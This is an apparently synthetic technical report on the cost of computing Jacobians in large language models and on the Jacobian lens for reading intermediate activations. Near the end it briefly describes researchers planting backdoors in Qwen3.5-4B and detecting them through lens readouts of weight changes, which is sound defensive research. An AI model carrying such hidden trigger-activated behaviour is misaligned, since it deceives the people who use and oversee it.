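# The cost of computing Jacobians in large language models, and how researchers sample positions, directions and layers to reduce it

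## What the Jacobian is and why computing all of it is expensive

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its first derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. If the function takes three numbers and returns two, its Jacobian has two rows and three columns. Engineers and statisticians have long used the Jacobian to approximate a complicated function with a linear one near a chosen point.

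Researchers who study large language models use the Jacobian in much the same way. A language model computes its output through many intermediate vectors of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody specified. With the Jacobian from one of these vectors to the model's output, a researcher can work out which predictions would rise and which would fall if the vector changed slightly. A small part of the Jacobian takes little compute. Calculating all of it, for every position in a text, every output and every layer, takes more compute than most researchers have, mostly because there are so many combinations.

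### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all large models are transformers, which hold one vector of length d_model for each token in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them instead of replacing them, which is why researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream.

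In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

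The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so a change at token 40 can affect the outputs at token 40 and later tokens, but not at tokens 1 to 39.

The example in this section is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), 32 layers, a d_model of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The example prompt is 128 tokens long, roughly a paragraph. The counts for this example were calculated for this report from those dimensions.

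### One layer, one source position, one target position

Pick a layer. Pick a source position s, where something will nudge the residual stream, and a target position t, where a researcher will look for the effect. Write h_s for the residual stream at s as it enters the layer, and z_t for the logits at t. The Jacobian is then

J(s→t) = ∂z_t / ∂h_s

For Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which the score of vocabulary token i at position t changes with coordinate j of the activation at position s. Shafran and Geva (2026) use the same matrix in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* to study why only some directions in a model's activations steer its output.

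Each layer has one such matrix for every pair of positions that the causal mask allows. Each matrix is also specific to one prompt, because a derivative describes a function at a particular point, and changing the prompt changes that point.

### A first-order estimate

Attribution, in this setting, means an estimate of how much an activation affects an output. To first order, if v is the change in the activation, the change in the logits is

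Δz ≈ J v

A toy function with a 2-by-3 Jacobian shows what the approximation leaves out. Let y₁ = x₁·x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃², at the point x = (2, 3, 1), where the outputs are 6 and 4. The Jacobian there is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If x₁ and x₂ each rise by 0.1, the Jacobian gives a predicted rise of 0.5 in y₁, to 6.5, and the true value is 6.51. If they each rise by 2, the prediction is 16 and the true value is 20. The error grows with the square of the change, so a change 20 times larger raises the error from 0.01 to 4.

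Shafran and Geva tested how far the approximation holds in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. They added vectors in 64 random directions, at 14 lengths from 0.3 to 128, and measured the change in the model's output distribution using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The measured changes closely matched those the Jacobian predicts.

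This result supports the method, but the test was fairly lenient. It measured the total change, not which tokens gained. Random directions also have less effect than the directions people actually steer with. In the same study, difference-of-means directions, which run from the average neutral activation to the average activation for a concept, had a 90.4% larger first-order effect on the output than random directions.

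The softmax causes another failure. To first order, the change in a token's probability is proportional to its current probability, so the estimate cannot predict a large rise for a token that starts near zero. Strong pushes can cause such rises. Shafran and Geva saw substantial probability move to previously unlikely tokens when the push had a length of 10 or more, most clearly in Llama and Mistral, but by then the text was becoming less fluent.

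The Jacobian also does not divide the output into shares that add up to the whole. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) multiplied the ordinary Jacobians of several open models by their input vectors and did not get the models' output vectors back. He could recover them, with a relative error of about one part in a million, only by treating the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of the feed-forward network as constants while differentiating. The resulting matrix is no longer the true derivative, and Golden notes that it reproduces the output only at the exact input where he computed it. The ordinary Jacobian is still the right matrix for finding how the output responds to a small change in an activation.

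### Reverse mode and forward mode

Nobody works out the derivatives of a language model by hand. Software does it by automatic differentiation, and it can go in either direction.

In reverse mode, the software runs the function once and keeps the intermediate values. The user then gives each output a weight, and the software works backwards from the outputs, multiplying by the local derivative at each step until it reaches the inputs. In the toy function, weights of (1, 0) on the two outputs give (3, 2, 0), the top row of the Jacobian, and weights of (0, 1) give (0, 1, 2), the bottom row, so two backward passes compute the whole matrix. Any other choice of weights also takes one pass. For example, (1, 1) gives (3, 3, 2), the sum of the rows. In general, a pass with weights u computes uᵀJ, which is called a vector-Jacobian product (VJP). The vector u is the output direction, and it is one-hot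 when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Forward mode starts from the inputs. The user picks a direction v in which to move them, and the software computes the resulting rate of change alongside the outputs. Moving x₁ alone gives the first column, (3, 0). The other two columns are (2, 1) and (0, 2). Each column takes one pass, so the whole matrix takes three. In general, each pass computes Jv, a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), which is the exact first-order change in all the outputs when the activation changes by v.

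The number of passes needed to compute the full Jacobian depends on its number of rows in reverse mode and its number of columns in forward mode. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the two modes get closer in the compute they require as the number of outputs grows. For a square Jacobian, both modes need the same number of passes.

How the outputs depend on the inputs usually determines whether a Jacobian takes less computation row by row or column by column. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) gives an example from outside interpretability, a training method whose Jacobian has one row for each of N training examples and one column for each of M parameters. Each row involves only one example, so computing the Jacobian row by row takes N single-example backward passes. Going column by column takes M × N single-example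 forward passes, because each column involves every example.

Transformers favour reverse mode for a different reason. One backward pass from a target position computes gradients at every layer, for that position and all earlier ones. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score the influence of every token in a prompt with a single backward pass. A forward-mode pass that starts at layer 10 gives no derivatives with respect to layer 9's activations, so covering all the layers of a 32-layer model requires a new pass from each one.

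Forward mode doesn't need to store intermediate values, but it works poorly with the fast GPU routines that large models run on. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for steering models, avoids it for that reason. It runs the upper part of the model twice, with the activation nudged by a ten-thousandth of v in one direction and then the other, and divides the difference in the outputs by the distance between the two nudges. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) instead uses the double-backward trick. Since uᵀJv is linear in u, its derivative with respect to u is Jv, so differentiating twice in reverse mode gives a forward-mode product. The fast attention routines don't support second derivatives, so this method has to use the slower ordinary ones.

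### Going through the final residual stream

Computing the full logit Jacobian row by row in reverse mode takes 128,256 backward passes per target position, one for each row.

Most of those passes would be redundant. Write r_t for the residual stream at position t after the last layer. The logits depend on everything earlier in the network only through r_t, by way of the normalisation and the unembedding matrix W. The chain rule then splits the Jacobian into three factors:

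∂z_t/∂h_s = W · N_t · ∂r_t/∂h_s

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and N_t is the derivative of the normalisation step at r_t, which can be computed with a short formula once r_t is known. Only the last factor, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, requires backpropagation through the layers. Each of the 128,256 rows of the logit Jacobian is a linear combination of that matrix's rows.

Computing the square matrix instead of the full logit Jacobian reduces the number of backward passes by a factor of about 31. Any row of the logit Jacobian can then be recovered exactly from the square matrix by multiplication.

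The output vector can be taken before or after the final normalisation. Liu and colleagues take it after, so the logits are W times that vector and N_t is included in the Jacobian they compute. For a single target position, the same information can be recovered either way. But N_t differs between positions, so a sum of the matrices over several target positions converts exactly into a sum of logit Jacobians only if the vector is taken after the normalisation.

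### The count for Llama-3.1-8B

The first source position can affect 128 target positions (itself and the 127 after it), the second can affect 127, and so on down to the last, which can affect only itself. That makes 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 source-target pairs.

The logit Jacobian for each pair has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, about 525 million. Over all pairs in a single paragraph of text, one layer has 4.34 trillion entries, which take up about 17 terabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. The residual-stream Jacobian is smaller, with 4,096 × 4,096 entries per pair, about 16.8 million. Over all pairs, that is 139 billion entries, or 554 gigabytes.

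The number of passes depends on whether the researcher wants a separate result for each target position. Separate results take one pass per output direction per target position, or 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 passes. Researchers can reduce this to 4,096 by applying the same output weights to every target position in a single pass, which sums the effects on those positions, just as weights of (1, 1) gave the sum of two rows in the toy function. The result still distinguishes the 128 source positions, but for each one it gives only the total effect on that position and all later ones. It doesn't show which tokens were affected, and a positive effect on one token can cancel a negative effect on another.

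A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes two floating-point operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 128 tokens, that is about 2 trillion operations. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not for weights takes about as many operations, because it multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix once, just as the forward pass multiplies by each matrix once.

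| One layer, one 128-token prompt | Backward passes | Operations | Entries | 32-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, targets separate | 16,416,768 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.34 trillion | 17.3 TB |
| Final residual stream, targets separate | 524,288 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 139 billion | 554 GB |
| Final residual stream, summed over targets | 4,096 | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB |

These operation counts are on the high side. A pass that stops halfway down the stack takes about half as many operations, and a pass from an early target position could skip later tokens. The rule of thumb also leaves out the operations attention uses to compare positions, which are a small part of the total at 128 tokens but not in a very long prompt. These corrections would change the counts by a factor of a few at most, whereas the rows of the table differ by factors of 31 and 128.

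On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the summed version would take about 21 seconds per prompt and the version with separate targets about 45 minutes. A thousand prompts would take about six hours with the summed version and about a month with separate targets. Real fitting times depend on hardware and batching as well as the number of operations.

Computing a full Jacobian is sometimes feasible, however. Golden used prompts such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", which is eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, and looked at only one target, the next word. That model has a d_model of 3,072, so the full Jacobian takes 3,072 backward passes and consists of eight square matrices, or about 300 megabytes (this report's calculation). Longer texts, more targets and more prompts make the computation much larger.

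### Compute and memory are separate problems

The memory needed to store a Jacobian and the computation needed to produce it are both large, but they have different causes and remedies. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) separates them for a generator, a network that turns short codes into data. The number of entries to store is the number of rows times the number of columns. Computing the Jacobian in reverse mode takes one backward pass per row, regardless of the number of columns.

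Each backward pass through a transformer goes through every layer, so computing the residual-stream Jacobian for all 32 layers takes the same 524,288 passes as computing it for one. Storing the result for all 32 would take about 17.7 terabytes, compared with 554 gigabytes for one.

A researcher who needs only an average over positions and prompts can save memory, but not compute. The software still has to run every backward pass, but it can add each row to a running total as soon as the row is computed and then discard the row. It then stores only one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix per layer, which takes 67 megabytes.

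Reverse mode also needs working memory, separate from the space for the finished matrix. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* explains, the values from the forward run have to stay in memory until the backward sweep has used them. For the example prompt, the residual stream across all layers takes another 67 megabytes, and the values inside the layers take several times more. These amounts are modest, but memory becomes a constraint when someone runs many output directions side by side to keep the chip busy, because the usual way of doing that copies the prompt and its activations for each direction. This batching saves time without reducing the number of operations.

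Many researchers avoid both problems by never forming the matrix. *FishBack* describes assembling the Jacobian at every step as "out of reach" in its appendix, given a d_model of 4,096 and a vocabulary of around 100,000. Its method needs only the Jacobian's action on particular vectors, and it computes each product with two partial forward passes and one partial backward pass. Shafran and Geva similarly use products to find the direction that best promotes a concept. They approximate it iteratively in at most 32 rounds of products, whereas building the matrix would have taken thousands of passes.

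This works when the researcher already knows which vector to multiply by. It helps much less when the researcher wants a matrix to keep and apply later to new activations. For example, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses such a matrix, an averaged Jacobian, to translate intermediate activations into vocabulary tokens.

### What a researcher can sample

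Someone who does need the matrix can save compute by calculating only part of it and treating that part as representative of the whole. They can sample positions, directions, layers and prompts.

Dropping a target position saves 4,096 backward passes when targets are handled separately, but dropping a source position saves only storage, because each backward pass gives the derivatives for all source positions at once. Distant pairs of positions may matter less. Shafran and Geva found that the effect of an intervention falls significantly at later positions in every model and layer they tested, so they limited their main analysis to the source position and the eight after it.

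But one of their examples shows why it would be a mistake to keep only the pairs where source and target are the same. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and they push along a direction for "green". The last position passes changes on to the output more than three times as strongly as earlier positions do, but the push is poorly aimed there. Its first-order effect on the prediction of "green" is 3.2 times larger seven tokens back, at the word "green" itself, than at the last position.

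Leaving out output directions is the most direct way to save compute, because each direction omitted saves one backward pass. It also looks promising because models respond strongly to changes along relatively few activation directions. Shafran and Geva measured the effective number of these directions, and the median for Llama-3.1-8B was 47 out of 4,096. Their measure weights each logit by the probability of its token, so the result does not mean that the Jacobian itself has only 47 directions. The sensitive directions also vary with the context, so picking a few once and reusing them everywhere is risky.

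Sampling layers mostly saves storage. It reduces compute only if the researcher drops the lowest layers, so that each backward pass can stop early. Shafran and Geva sampled five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way up. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* uses only layer 17 for 28 relations that link a subject to one of its attributes. In that paper's sweep over layers, layer 17 was the best for a linear map of the relation in 15 of the 28 cases, and the best layers for the others ranged from 5 to 23.

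Each new prompt requires computing the Jacobian again, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of prompts. How many prompts a researcher needs depends on how much Jacobians differ from text to text, and the evidence suggests they differ a lot. When Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting the same concept in different contexts, the directions were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the direction computed for the context itself. An average over a few prompts could therefore depend heavily on which prompts were used, especially in early layers.

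## The Jacobian lens: every direction, with positions summed

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations from the middle of a language model into vocabulary tokens. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were looking for concepts that a model uses internally and could put into words, whether or not those words appear in its output.

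The J-lens saves compute by summing the effects over all target positions in each backward pass, but it still uses every output direction.

An older and simpler tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares it with the J-lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it with the number of legs, the model has to identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. With the logit lens, the lower layers give tokens such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" take over at layer 25. The comparison uses one prompt with a known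 answer, so it only illustrates the method and doesn't test it.

### The definition and the readout

With h_s for the source activation and r_t for the final residual stream, as before, the J-lens matrix for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂r_t/∂h_s over prompts, source positions s and target positions t ≥ s

The average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. It produces one square matrix per layer.

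Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many unrelated texts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the words a concept generally leads to with the concept's effect in that prompt. In the web prompt, strengthening the spider concept should make "eight" more likely. In most other texts about spiders it would not, but it might well make the word "spider" more likely later in the text. Averaging should keep the general effect and remove the one specific to the prompt.

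To translate an activation h, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the unembedding matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a single token's score before the softmax as the inner product of h with a fixed direction for that token, divided by a scale that is the same for every token. The ranking of tokens therefore depends only on these inner products. The directions, called J-lens vectors, are the rows of W·J_ℓ, adjusted where necessary for the learned gain in the final normalisation. Each vector corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, so a concept without a single-token name has no vector, which is one of the method's main limitations.

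The lens's definition does not guarantee a good readout. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation and omits the constant term that a linear approximation normally has.

The lens averages the Jacobians before normalising. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study AI agents, points out that this differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits, so a token's score in the lens is not its average first-order change in logit.

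### One backward pass per coordinate

The published pseudocode handles each prompt like this:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick coordinate i of the final residual stream. Give it a weight of 1 at every target position, and give every other coordinate a weight of 0.
3. Run one backward pass. At each layer, this gives a gradient of d_model numbers for every source position.
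4. At each layer, average the gradients over the source positions. The result is row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining coordinates.

After the last prompt, the program averages the matrices over prompts, entry by entry, for each layer.

Fitting the lens for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 prompts takes about 4.1 million backward passes, but this happens only once per model. After that, translating an activation means multiplying it by J_ℓ, normalising the result and multiplying by W.

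The formula leaves some details open, and mistakes in them are hard to spot. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model, reports four wrong attempts before matching a published lens, all of which gave plausible numbers. In the reference code, for example, the activation for layer ℓ is the residual stream leaving that layer. Using the stream that enters it produces the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise.

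### Three tokens, six pairs

The table illustrates step 3 for a prompt of three tokens, where the causal mask allows six pairs of source and target positions. It lists made-up values for one entry, in row i and column j, at each pair.

| Source | Effect at target 1 | Effect at target 2 | Effect at target 3 | Value from one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Token 2 | none | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
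| Token 3 | none | none | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Because coordinate i has a weight of 1 at every target, the pass returns the row totals in the last column.

The three totals are equal, although the effects behind them differ. Token 1 lowers the coordinate at position 3, but its total doesn't show this, because effects of 0.4 at each of the three targets would also add up to 1.2. No later calculation can recover the separate effects from the totals, so a researcher who wants all six values has to run three passes for this coordinate, one per target.

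The J-lens doesn't need the separate effect on each target, because its definition averages over targets. Running a separate pass for each target and adding the results would give the same matrix, apart from rounding. Summing therefore reduces computation without introducing sampling error, unlike most ways of making a Jacobian faster to compute. The lost detail matters when someone wants to know which later tokens an activation affected, or wants to weight near and distant targets differently.

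The source positions stay separate until step 4, so a researcher can leave some out, or average groups of them separately, without running more passes.

### Why the sum can stand in for the average

Gurnee and colleagues' formula averages over both source and target positions, but their reference implementation sums over the targets and averages only over the sources, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba models (a non-transformer design), defines the matrix the way the code computes it, as the derivative of the summed final vectors. Targets earlier than the source need no special treatment because their derivatives are zero.

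In the three-token example, the code averages the three totals and gets 1.2. The average over the six pairs is 3.6 / 6 = 0.6, half as much. For a prompt of T tokens, every entry of the code's matrix is (T + 1)/2 times the average over pairs. For 128 tokens, the factor is 64.5.

The final normalisation removes such a factor. Most current open models use RMS normalisation, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* writes as

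norm(z) = Γz / r(z)

where Γ is a learned gain for each coordinate and r(z) is the root mean square of z. Doubling z also doubles r(z), so the result stays the same. With a gain of 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both normalise to about (0.85, 1.13). A lens that is 64.5 times too large therefore gives the same token scores, except for a negligible difference from the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

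This works only if all the prompts have the same length. If some have 64 tokens and others 128, the factors are 32.5 and 64.5, and the longer prompts count about twice as much in the final average. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using 128-token prompts throughout, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cut their passages to the same length.

It also depends on giving every pair the same weight. A reader could take the formula to mean averaging over each source's targets first, then over the sources. In the example, that gives 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 for the three tokens, and about 0.73 overall. The ratio between this value and the code's would vary from entry to entry, so normalisation could not remove the difference.

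The size of J_ℓ does matter for steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen multiple of a J-lens vector to an activation. If the vector is 64.5 times longer, the same multiple changes the activation by 64.5 times as much. The size doesn't matter when a researcher removes the part of an activation that lies along a vector, because that part doesn't depend on the vector's length.

### Derivatives and regression

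The J-lens's other main competitor is the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also uses one matrix per layer, plus a constant vector, but both are trained to make the readout at each layer match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues call this objective correlational, whereas the J-lens is built from causal effects.

How different the two approaches are in principle depends on the activations. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the averaged Jacobian with the best linear fit by least squares. Suppose an output is a smooth function f of an activation h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution. A result known as Stein's identity then gives

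average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope from ordinary linear regression, so in this case averaging derivatives and fitting a line give the same matrix.

A one-dimensional example shows why the Gaussian assumption matters. Let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean, variance and average derivative stay the same, but f(h) always equals h, so the regression slope is 1.

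Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both errors shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output. They think the larger errors in early layers explain why the J-lens fails there. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' report that readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Shafran and Geva's results suggest another contributing cause. If the best direction for a concept differs widely between contexts in early layers, an average over contexts will cancel much of the signal.

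The J-lens still differs from a regression, because the identity treats the output as a function of h alone. In a transformer, the output also depends on the activations at other positions, which correlate with h because they come from the same text. A derivative with respect to h holds those activations fixed, while a regression slope includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany h. For example, an activation for "spider" might predict "eight" in a regression simply because texts about spiders often mention legs. This difference between the J-lens and a regression would remain even if every activation were Gaussian.

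### Tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, several languages, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Every intermediate concept is a single token, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt.

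Their first measure is pass@k, the share of intermediate concepts that appear among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They plotted it against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that mostly predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

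Individual readouts show the same tendency. On a multi-step prompt, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranks "red", the answer, first from 38% of the depth upwards, and "Mars" appears only lower in the list in some layers.

The measure is lenient toward all three lenses in some ways. It doesn't count the irrelevant tokens that appear alongside the right one. It also accepts a concept found at any layer, so the logit lens gets credit for concepts it misses in earlier layers but finds in late ones. The scores therefore probably understate the J-lens's advantage in the middle of the model. The researchers also knew which word to look for, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not.

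A lens could also display a concept without having found the direction the model uses in its computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the residual stream's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed. On the multi-step prompts, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

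That result is somewhat expected, because the J-lens is built from derivatives and so favours directions to which the output is sensitive. KL divergence also counts any change in the output, including changes that only degrade it. Swapping two concepts is a stricter test, because it succeeds only if the model's top answer changes to the one that fits the new concept. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector, 1 unit of the "ant" vector and a remainder at right angles to both, the swap gives it 1 unit of "spider" and 3 units of "ant" and leaves the remainder unchanged. In the spider example, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 legs to 6.

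Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors at three model sizes, but they are far from reliable. In a related experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that used the same concept in different ways, such as asking for a country's capital, language or continent. According to *J-Space*, the model gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 of 192 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

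Swaps worked better when the model only had to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then say which one it was. After they swapped in a different item, that item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping J-lens vectors appears to change what the model reports somewhat more reliably than what it works out from the concept.

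In the first third of the model, the J-lens vectors are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, their cosine similarity with the logit-lens vectors rises from near zero to around 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. This is where the J-lens most often reveals concepts that the logit lens misses. The readouts then converge, and in the last few layers all three lenses show the model's next-token prediction. Someone interested only in late layers therefore gains little from fitting a J-lens, since the logit lens gives similar readouts there without any backward passes.

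### Next-token prediction

Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each lens, at each layer, matches the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens matches best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst on this measure through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens.

They accept this and call it "a feature rather than a defect". They did not optimise the J-lens to predict the output, and the directions that best predict the output did worse in the tests of recovering concepts and changing answers.

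The way the code adds up targets supports their argument. In a 128-token prompt, only 128 of the 8,256 causal pairs, or about 1.6%, have the same source and target position. These pairs describe an activation's effect on the prediction at its own position, which is what the next-token measure evaluates. Yan and colleagues found that effects tend to be large where source and target coincide, so these pairs contribute more than their 1.6% share, but the other pairs still shift the matrix towards words that may come later.

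The tuned lens's lead in early layers also has little to do with the activations there. Gurnee and colleagues found that it comes almost entirely from the constant vector, which adds the same guess whatever the input. When they removed that vector, the tuned lens's readouts became nearly identical to the logit lens's.

A badly fitted J-lens would also predict the next token poorly, so a low score doesn't show whether the lens is faulty. Anyone who changes the fitting procedure to save compute needs another check, such as pass@k on known concepts or a direct comparison with a fully computed matrix.

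### Target layer, attention patterns and aggregation

Gurnee and colleagues also tried five ways of computing the matrix on Sonnet 4.5, each with a mean and a median version, and report fairly consistent results across them. With about ten prompts or more, the choice of positions and the number of prompts also made little difference.

The formula starts the backward pass at the final residual stream, but the default for Sonnet 4.5 starts it one layer earlier, skipping the last transformer block. Including that block sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, perhaps because the block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. Starting at the penultimate layer with mean aggregation was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

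Starting earlier saves only a little compute, roughly one layer's share of each pass. The readout still applies the final normalisation and unembedding, so it skips the last block, just as the logit lens skips every remaining block. Lenses with different targets are different matrices, so any comparison between them has to account for the target. The published lens for Olmo 3 7B, which has 32 layers, uses the output of the 31st as its target, and its matrix at that layer is exactly the identity.

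Another choice is whether to include the effect of changes in attention weights. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from different positions, and a small change in an activation can alter both the values and the weights. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the values 5 and 1, so its output is 3. If a change in an activation moves a tenth of the total weight from the second value to the first, the output rises to 3.4, although neither value has changed. An ordinary backward pass includes this effect. The frozen variant excludes it by blocking gradients through the queries and keys, which determine the weights, and keeps only the effect through the values.

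Freezing the attention pattern takes the same number of backward passes, but the resulting matrix is no longer the true derivative. In the tests, freezing could increase the effect of ablating the lens's directions. This may be because shifts in attention depend heavily on the particular text, so they add more noise than signal to an average over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues don't establish this explanation, and the gain applies to ablation, not to the recovery of concepts.

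The last choice is how to combine the Jacobians from different prompts. Some prompts produce Jacobians with far larger entries than others, and these can dominate a mean. If an entry is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.2 in five prompts, its mean is 2.0 and its median is 0.2. Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median of each entry but found no clear benefit. They also considered dropping prompts whose whole matrix was unusually large.

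An exact median also takes much more memory than a mean, which requires only a running total. The median requires every prompt's value for each entry, so for Llama-3.1-8B, storing the matrices from 1,000 prompts takes 67 gigabytes per layer, or about 2.1 terabytes for all 32 layers. A program could use less memory by processing the entries in blocks, but it would then have to repeat backward passes or write the values to disk.

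Tests outside Anthropic show that the plain mean leaves noise in the lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in Qwen3.5-4B and tried to identify each behaviour from the change in the model's weights. They used different lenses to turn the main directions of that change into tokens, then checked how high the words for the hidden behaviour ranked. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the ranking that combined all the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, the median rank of the best whale token improved from 48 to 7, while its combined rank worsened from 28 to 43.

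A later version, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, performed better. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians of each cluster separately and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights, which can be negative. It also changes the backward pass to stop noise from building up in the normalisation and feed-forward steps. With this lens, the whale token had a median rank of 2.5 and a combined rank of 1, and the combined rank was better than the logit lens's in all 12 settings. The clustering needs no extra backward passes, because each pass already keeps the source positions separate. But fitting the weights requires tasks with known intermediate concepts, so the J++-lens, unlike the original, needs labelled examples as well as ordinary text.

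## Measured fitting costs, from GPT-2 Medium to a 950-billion-parameter model

The number of operations needed to fit a J-lens depends on four quantities:

operations ≈ 2 · P · T · d_model · n

P is the number of parameters that process each token, T is the number of tokens in a prompt, and n is the number of prompts. One backward pass takes about 2 · P · T operations, and each prompt takes one pass for every coordinate of the final residual stream.

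The formula doesn't give the running time, which depends on how fully the passes use the hardware, or the number of prompts a good lens requires. Researchers have had to find these by timing real fits and measuring how accurate the resulting matrices are.

### GPT-2 Medium on one GPU

An independent engineer timed the fit on GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and a d_model of 1,024, using a single L4, a small Nvidia data-centre GPU. Each 128-token prompt took 22.4 seconds, and the engineer estimated that 1,000 prompts would require about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A run of 100 prompts took 40 minutes, or 24 seconds each. At these rates, 1,000 prompts would take between six and seven hours.

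The engineer's cost formula looks like the one above, with N in place of P, but defines N as a fitted constant of about 0.95. That value gives about 250 million operations for 1,000 prompts, which is too low by a factor of more than 300 million, so N must be a parameter count. The 0.95 is probably the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations, for which the engineer reports the same number.

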